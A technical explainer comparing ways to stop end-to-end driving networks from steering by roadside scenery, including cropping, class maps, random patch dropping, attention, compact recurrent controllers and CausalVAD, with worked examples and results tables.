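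The roadside remains, because grass lies on the ground and the ground is below the horizon. Suppose a level camera at height h looks along a flat road. A point on the ground at distance Z ahead and X to the side appears

v = f·h/Z pixels below the horizon and u = f·X/Z pixels from the centre,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Dividing one by the other gives u = (X/h)·v. If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground and the road ends 3 m to the right, then u = 2v. Ten pixels below the horizon, the road edge is only 20 pixels from the centre. In an image 200 pixels wide, the roadside fills the other 80 pixels of that row on the right. The verge therefore sits in the upper corners of the cropped image, which is where ALVINN's dark triangle was.

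To remove this verge completely, the crop would have to start 50 pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 200 pixels, the network would receive only the nearest 200 × 1.5/50 = 6 m of road, which is far too little for driving at speed. A triangular mask would fit the road better, but only while the road is straight and the car is in its usual position.

Cropping also removes traffic lights and overhead signs, and on a steep hill a fixed crop can cut off the road ahead. Cropping is a sensible first step for a network that only keeps its lane, but it would not have prevented ALVINN's failure at the bridge.

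### Replacing the image with a map of object classes

A more thorough measure is to have a second network label every pixel with a class, such as "road" or "vehicle", and give the driving network only the labels. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) uses just two classes, "road" and "not road". Its driving network takes the labeled image and a route command, and outputs the directions of two points, 5 m and 20 m ahead, that the car should drive through. An ordinary controller then turns the wheel and sets the speed.

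Grass and concrete look the same on such a map, because both are labeled "not road". In the two-cue example, this amounts to deleting g. The network can then use only the road edge, with a weight of 0.8, which gives the larger error on ordinary roads.

The researchers trained the labelling network on Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs from dozens of cities. They trained the driving network on 28 hours of simulated driving in CARLA's first town, in clear weather and without traffic. They gave it the labelling network's imperfect maps instead of the simulator's perfect ones, so that it learned to cope with labelling errors.

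In cloudy weather after rain, networks that drove from camera images completed no trips, even in the town where they had trained, unless their training included other kinds of weather. The network with class maps did better in this weather than an image-based network trained in 12 kinds of weather.

The researchers then moved the networks to a one-fifth-scale truck without further training. On 11 short drives of 10 to 50 m, the best image-based network succeeded 27% of the time. The network with class maps succeeded 82% of the time, or 100% when trained with data augmentation. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 km and 23 turns, the augmented version missed four turns but made each on the second attempt. It needed rescuing once, when it got stuck with two wheels on the kerb.

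Much of the gain came from having the network plan points instead of controlling the car directly, not only from the class map. A version that went from the map straight to steering and throttle drove poorly, while an image-based network that planned points completed about twice as many trips in the new town as one that controlled the car directly.

Background reliance can also move into the labelling network. If that network learns to label any surface between two strips of grass as road, it may label a bridge barrier as road too. This is less likely than the original fault, because an image of 200 by 88 pixels supplies 17,600 labels instead of one steering angle, and a patch of grass predicts few of them. The choice of training images matters a good deal. On real test images, the overlap between predicted and correct labels was 87.4% for a network trained on Cityscapes, but 56.7% for one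 trained in simulation. An engineer can look at the label map of a bridge scene and see whether the barrier is mislabelled, which is much easier than working out why a steering angle is wrong.

The list of classes determines what the driving network can use. If "vegetation" is a class, the input again includes the grass line, possibly with a sharper outline than in the photograph. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) compared four lists of classes in the CARLA simulator, using its perfect labels and testing in a new town and new weather.

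| Classes | What the list contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, red and green lights, pavement, buildings, fences, poles, vegetation, walls, signs, other | Cautious driving; often ran out of time |
| 7 | Road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians, red and green lights, pavement | Slightly better than 14 classes at every level of traffic |
| 6 | The same without pavement | 67% of trips completed |
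| 5 | The same without lane markings, which count as road | 29% of trips completed |

Going from 14 classes to 7 removes mostly background and leaves the rest of the training unchanged, so the resulting improvement is unusually direct evidence that background information in the input can hurt performance. But the improvement was small, and chance differences between trained copies of the network could account for some of it.

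In the last row, leaving out one class that the network needed cut its success by more than half, even though every remaining label was perfect. A driving network that receives class maps cannot recover a cue that has no class, whereas one trained with an attention loss can still use a cue that its target map left out. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their two-class map lacks lane markings, signs, traffic lights and other road users. Before training, an engineer should check the class list against every task-relevant cue on the intended route, including temporary ones such as traffic cones.

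Labeling images takes a long time, but a driving network doesn't need very detailed labels. Behl and colleagues estimate that precise outlines take about 300 seconds per class and image, so outlining 14 classes on 6,400 images would take some 7,500 hours. They also tried six classes on 1,600 images, with rough labels and plain boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and lights, which takes about 50 hours. The network trained with these simpler labels completed 58% of its trips, compared with 50% for the one trained with 14 precisely outlined classes.

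The cheap version also varied less between trained copies. Five copies completed 55% to 61% of their trips. Five copies of the image-based network from Codevilla and colleagues' 2019 study averaged 26%, and the best completed about twice as many trips as the worst. The cheap version had a smaller advantage over the best published copy of that network, and the two were nearly equal in dense traffic and new weather, at 32% and 31%.

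### Pre-trained features with patches dropped at random

Class maps require somebody to decide in advance what matters. Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *See Less, Drive Better*, avoid that decision by hiding random parts of the scene. They start from BLIP-2, a large model that other researchers had already trained on images and text, and leave its weights unchanged. A small driving network learns to steer from BLIP-2's features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of the image. Their method, Stochastic Patch Selection, works as follows:

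1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches.
2. Choose a fixed share of the patches at random, for example half of them.
3. Compute BLIP-2's features for the chosen patches only.
4. Fill the places of the other patches with zeros, so that each chosen patch keeps its position in the grid.
5. Calculate the steering and throttle from this incomplete grid.

The choice is new for every image, both in training and when the car drives.

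The method relies on the patch features being redundant, because BLIP-2's attention layers have already mixed information between the patches. The researchers measured this redundancy with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the features vary most. Over 10,000 images, 17 of the 64 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. Among the 128 patches with the strongest features, 14 directions accounted for the same share.

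This explains why a network can lose half of the patches and still drive, but it doesn't prove that the patches duplicate one another. An image with only road, grass and sky might need just a few directions, yet each patch would still be the only record of what lies at its position. The strong correlations that Mallak and colleagues found between patches in the same image are better evidence of duplication.

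Random dropping could reduce background reliance because the network can never count on any one patch. In the two-cue example, suppose that the road edge and the grass line lie in different patches, and that the method keeps each with probability p. The average squared error becomes

1 − 2p(a + b) + p(1.25a² + b²) + 2p²ab,

and least squares gives

a = (1 − p)/(1.25 − p²) and b = (1.25 − p)/(1.25 − p²).

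With every patch kept (p = 1), the road edge has a weight of 0, as before. With half kept, its weight rises to 0.5, and the grass has a weight of 0.75. The network now needs the road edge for images in which the grass is hidden, so it learns a backup cue that it never learns in ordinary training. When the grass is missing and the correct turn is 10 degrees, the network steers 5 degrees if the road patch is kept.

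This argument is weaker for real grass, which fills many patches. If each patch stays with probability p, a cue that covers n patches disappears completely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When half the patches stay, a lane marking in 2 patches disappears from a quarter of the images, but a grass verge in 10 patches disappears from only about one in a thousand. Training would then push the network to find a backup for the lane marking more than for the grass. Pomerleau's random pixel noise had the same weakness.

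The method also fills hidden patches with zeros, whereas a patch on a real bridge contains concrete. The network could learn to use the road edge only when it detects the zeros, as it could with seams in edited images.

Mallak and colleagues tested the method in VISTA, a simulator that builds new views from about two hours of recorded real driving. They trained only on rural roads in dry summer daylight. The score is the share of a 20-second drive that passes before the car crosses a lane boundary, gets too close to an object or points more than 30 degrees away from the lane's direction, averaged over 100 drives. The table shows some of their results with other cars on the road. The third column shows results for an earlier method that uses the same kind of features but drops no patches.

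| Test condition | Convolutional network | All patches | Half of the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry summer day (as in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rural, snow | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rural, summer night | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Urban, dry summer day | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Urban, rain | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Urban, summer night | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 14 unfamiliar conditions | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

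Most of the improvement over the convolutional network came from the pre-trained features. Dropping patches added 6 points on average. The largest gain, 20 points, was on urban roads on a dry summer day, when the season, weather and light matched training but the surroundings did not. This would be expected if dropping patches reduces reliance on rural scenery, but urban roads also differ from rural ones in width, markings and layout, so the result is only suggestive.

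The best share of patches to keep is uncertain. Keeping 70%, 50% and 30% gave average scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.89. The researchers also tried removing the hidden patches instead of filling them with zeros, and deciding separately for each patch whether to keep it. Eight of the nine versions beat the method that keeps every patch, but the individual scores varied unevenly. On urban roads on a dry summer day, one approach scored 0.79, 0.65 and 0.77 as the share fell from 70% to 30%, which looks more like chance than an effect of the share.

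The same paper includes a small experiment that identifies background objects explicitly. A language model listed things in the training scenes, such as trees, and suggested plausible replacements, such as houses. The researchers then swapped the matching features in some of the training images and trained the best network a little further, which raised the score by another 1.7% on average. This method resembles replacing the roadside in the image itself, but it takes less work and leaves no visible seams.

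Mallak and colleagues also ran the network in a full-size Lexus without further training. The car followed a rural road in a park and drove through an underground car park, where it avoided cones and boxes. The paper gives no count of interventions, so the drives show that the method can work on a real car but not how reliably it does so.

The measured times add up to 2.19 seconds per image with all patches and 1.13 seconds with half of them. This is a speedup of 1.9 times, less than the 2.4 times the paper reports, which comes from adding up the percentage savings of separate components. A car at 50 km/h travels about 16 m in 1.13 seconds, so anyone planning to use the method at such speeds would need to check the timing on their own hardware first.

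### Letting the network choose its regions

A network can learn which image regions to use, instead of having patches hidden at random. *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020) adds a layer that assigns a weight to each of a fixed set of image regions. The network steers using the weighted features, and an engineer can see from the weights which regions counted most. In CARLA, the network drove better with this layer than without it.

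The network learns its attention weights from the steering loss alone, so nothing penalizes it for relying on the grass. In the two-cue example, it would give the grass region all the weight. The layer makes this reliance easier to notice, but preventing it requires an attention loss or different training data.

### Compact recurrent controllers

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, made the part of the network that decides the steering very small. Their controller takes 32 image features as input and has 19 neurons and 253 connections, or synapses. If every neuron received all 32 features and the outputs of all 19 neurons, there would be 19 × (32 + 19) = 969 connections, so the design leaves out about three quarters of them.

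The wiring is based on a worm's nervous system and has four layers. Sensory neurons take in the image features and pass them to interneurons, which filter and combine them. Command neurons also connect to one another, so they can retain information from earlier images. A motor neuron outputs the steering. The open-source package ncps builds this wiring automatically, so the design is easy to try, but it works only on sequences of images.

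The neurons are unusual too. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, describe the state xᵢ of neuron i by

dxᵢ/dt = gₗ(eₗ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼᵢ S(aⱼᵢyⱼ + bⱼᵢ)(eⱼᵢ − xᵢ).

The first term slowly pulls the neuron back to its resting value, eₗ, at a rate gₗ. In the second term, yⱼ is the signal from neuron or feature j, and S is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A stronger signal opens the synapse more, so the synapse pulls the neuron harder towards its own target value, eⱼᵢ. The numbers gⱼᵢ, aⱼᵢ and bⱼᵢ set the synapse's maximum strength and how it opens.

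Suppose a neuron has one synapse, with gₗ = 1, eₗ = 0, gⱼᵢ = 3 and eⱼᵢ = 1. When the synapse is closed, dx/dt = −x, and the neuron settles at 0 with a time constant of 1. When the synapse is fully open, dx/dt = −x + 3(1 − x) = 3 − 4x, so the neuron settles at 0.75, four times as fast. The input changes how fast the neuron responds as well as the value it settles at, which is why the researchers call these "liquid time-constant" neurons.

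Lechner and colleagues report that their network was more robust and generalised better than far larger ones. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, had the lowest error on recordings but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed its input images. Here too, choosing a network by its open-loop error would have meant choosing the wrong one.

Hasani says in AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) that the network's attention focuses on the kerbside and the horizon, and that this is unique among AI systems. NVIDIA's maps of PilotNet had already highlighted lane lines and road edges in 2017, so the pattern was not new. A map focused on the horizon also doesn't show what the network uses there, because the verges, trees and walls beside a straight road converge towards the same point as the road.

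A convolutional network processes the image first and passes the 32 features to the 19 neurons. The researchers train both parts together. According to AIhub, the whole system has 75,000 adjustable numbers. With four numbers per synapse, the 253 synapses account for about 1,000 of them, so nearly all the rest are in the convolutional part, which can detect grass as easily as any other convolutional network. The position of the grass line is a single number, so it fits easily into 32 features and needs only one path through the controller to reach the motor neuron. The controller's small size makes it easier to inspect but does not ensure that it steers by the right cue.

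The saliency maps have the same limitation. Farsang and colleagues computed them with VisualBackProp on the convolutional part, so they do not show what the 19 neurons did with the features. The maps highlighted mainly the road and its edges for networks with the sparse wiring, but also irrelevant areas for fully connected ones. The wiring can influence the convolutional part through joint training, so the difference may be real, but it still needs to be checked with an edit test.

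They tested whether the good results came from the unusual neurons or the sparse wiring. They compared chemical synapses, which open and close as in the equation above, with electrical ones, which have a fixed strength. All the networks trained on human driving in both summer and winter, then drove 125 times per season in VISTA. Only the fully connected network with electrical synapses crashed when the researchers added moderate random noise to the images. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a crash at twice that noise variance.

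| Synapses and wiring | Neurons | Adjustable numbers in the controller | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 11% | 1% |
| Chemical, fully connected | 19 | 6,365 | 18% | 2% |
| Electrical, sparse | 19 | 482 | 20% | 8% |
| Electrical, sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 5% | 3% |
| Electrical, fully connected | 64 | 8,320 | 68% | 25% |

Wiring made the biggest difference. Among networks with 64 electrical neurons, sparse wiring cut summer crashes from 68% to 5%. The evidence for chemical synapses is weaker. Among the sparse networks with about 1,830 adjustable numbers, the electrical one crashed about 6 times in summer and the chemical one about 14 times. By the rough rule for takeovers, that difference of 8 could be chance, because it is below 2√20 ≈ 9. Chemical synapses gave smoother driving in most conditions, though.

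Adding random noise also does little to test whether a network relies on the background. ALVINN showed that noise hides lane markings more than grass, so a network that steered entirely by the verge might do very well in this test.

*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics* extended the comparison to more kinds of recurrent network, each with 19 fully connected neurons. A newer design, in which the input controls the neuron's speed in two ways, had the most stable saliency maps when the researchers added noise to 1,600 images from each season. A stable map can still highlight the wrong thing, such as the same verge with and without noise. Both follow-up studies share authors with the 2020 paper, so they are not independent replications.

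### Subtracting context inside a planner

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to remove spurious correlations between the stages of VAD, a planner that works with queries for objects and lane elements. They draw a causal graph of how information flows through VAD. In the graph, camera images produce a top-down map of the surroundings, which produces the object and lane queries. Together, these produce queries for the movements of other road users. The planned path depends on those movements and on the lanes.

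Several shared causes in the graph could mislead the planner. For example, if other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, including empty ones. The junction is then a confounder, because it affects both the planner's input and the expert's actions.

Statisticians correct for a known confounder Z with backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z).

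S is what the planner receives, Y is the action, and "do" means setting S by hand instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose the expert brakes behind a braking car 90% of the time at junctions and 70% elsewhere. Suppose also that 80% of the braking cars in the data are at junctions, but only 20% of all driving is. The plain average is then 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86%, and the adjusted figure is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 70 = 74%. The adjustment weights each context by how common it is overall, so the link between braking cars and junctions no longer distorts the result.

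A driving network has no list of its confounders, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute. They run a finished VAD planner over the training data, collect its queries, and group similar ones. The centres of the groups form a fixed dictionary of typical contexts, with 10 entries for objects, 3 for lane elements and 6 for road users' movements. They then train a new planner with added modules that estimate how much of each query the dictionary can explain, and subtract part of it:

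new query = old query − G × (part explained by the dictionary),

where G is a learned gate between 0 and 1. A similar module corrects the scores with which the planner classifies objects and lane elements. The additions take only 6 milliseconds per image.

This is a practical approximation of backdoor adjustment, as the paper says, but a loose one. The dictionary holds whatever is common in the training data, including genuine causes. The training loss is also the same as VAD's, so if a spurious cue helps match the expert's path, the gate can learn to leave it in place.

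| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Average path error on recordings | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Planned paths that would collide | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| Path error on turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Path error with the car's speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Path error with the speed input set to 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 6.01 m |
| Path error with strong noise in the lane features | 2.35 m | 0.86 m |
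| Routes completed in Bench2Drive | 14.2% | 19.4% |

CausalVAD is clearly better than VAD-tiny, the small version of VAD it is based on. The evidence that it relies less on false cues is mixed. Setting the speed input to zero multiplied the path error by about nine for both planners, so CausalVAD still depended heavily on the car's speed. It did much better than VAD-tiny when the speed input was absurdly high. The test with noisy lane features is hard to interpret, because a planner that ignored the lanes would also pass it.

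These tests also provide little evidence about scenery. The lane queries cover only lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries, so a grass verge again has no query of its own. The verge could still influence the plan through the view from above, because all the queries come from that view.

Perception-guided self-supervision, a 2025 method, changes the planner's training target instead. The planner learns mainly from the outputs of its own perception stage, such as lane centrelines and the predicted movements of other road users, and less from the expert's exact path. This should reduce the effect of noise in the expert's driving, but it would not correct a perception stage that relies on roadside grass to locate the centreline.

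### What the tests changed

None of the studies above tested its measure by changing the background alone.

| Measure | What differed in the tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping above the horizon | No comparison with full images | Loss of traffic lights and high signs |
| Class maps | Town, weather, and simulator or real road | Labelling; loss of any cue without a class |
| Random patch dropping | Season, weather, light, road users, and rural or urban roads | A large pre-trained model that may be slow |
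| Compact recurrent controller | Season and random pixel noise | Needs sequences of images |
| CausalVAD | Speed input, internal features, type of manoeuvre and benchmark | Training a planner twice |

Behl and colleagues came closest by removing mostly background classes from the input, but they tested in a town where the streets had also changed. Class maps are the best choice of the five for a lane-keeping network because only they completely remove the roadside's appearance from what the driving network receives. An engineer can test them by replacing the verge in recorded images and checking separately whether the labels of the road pixels change and whether the steering changes.
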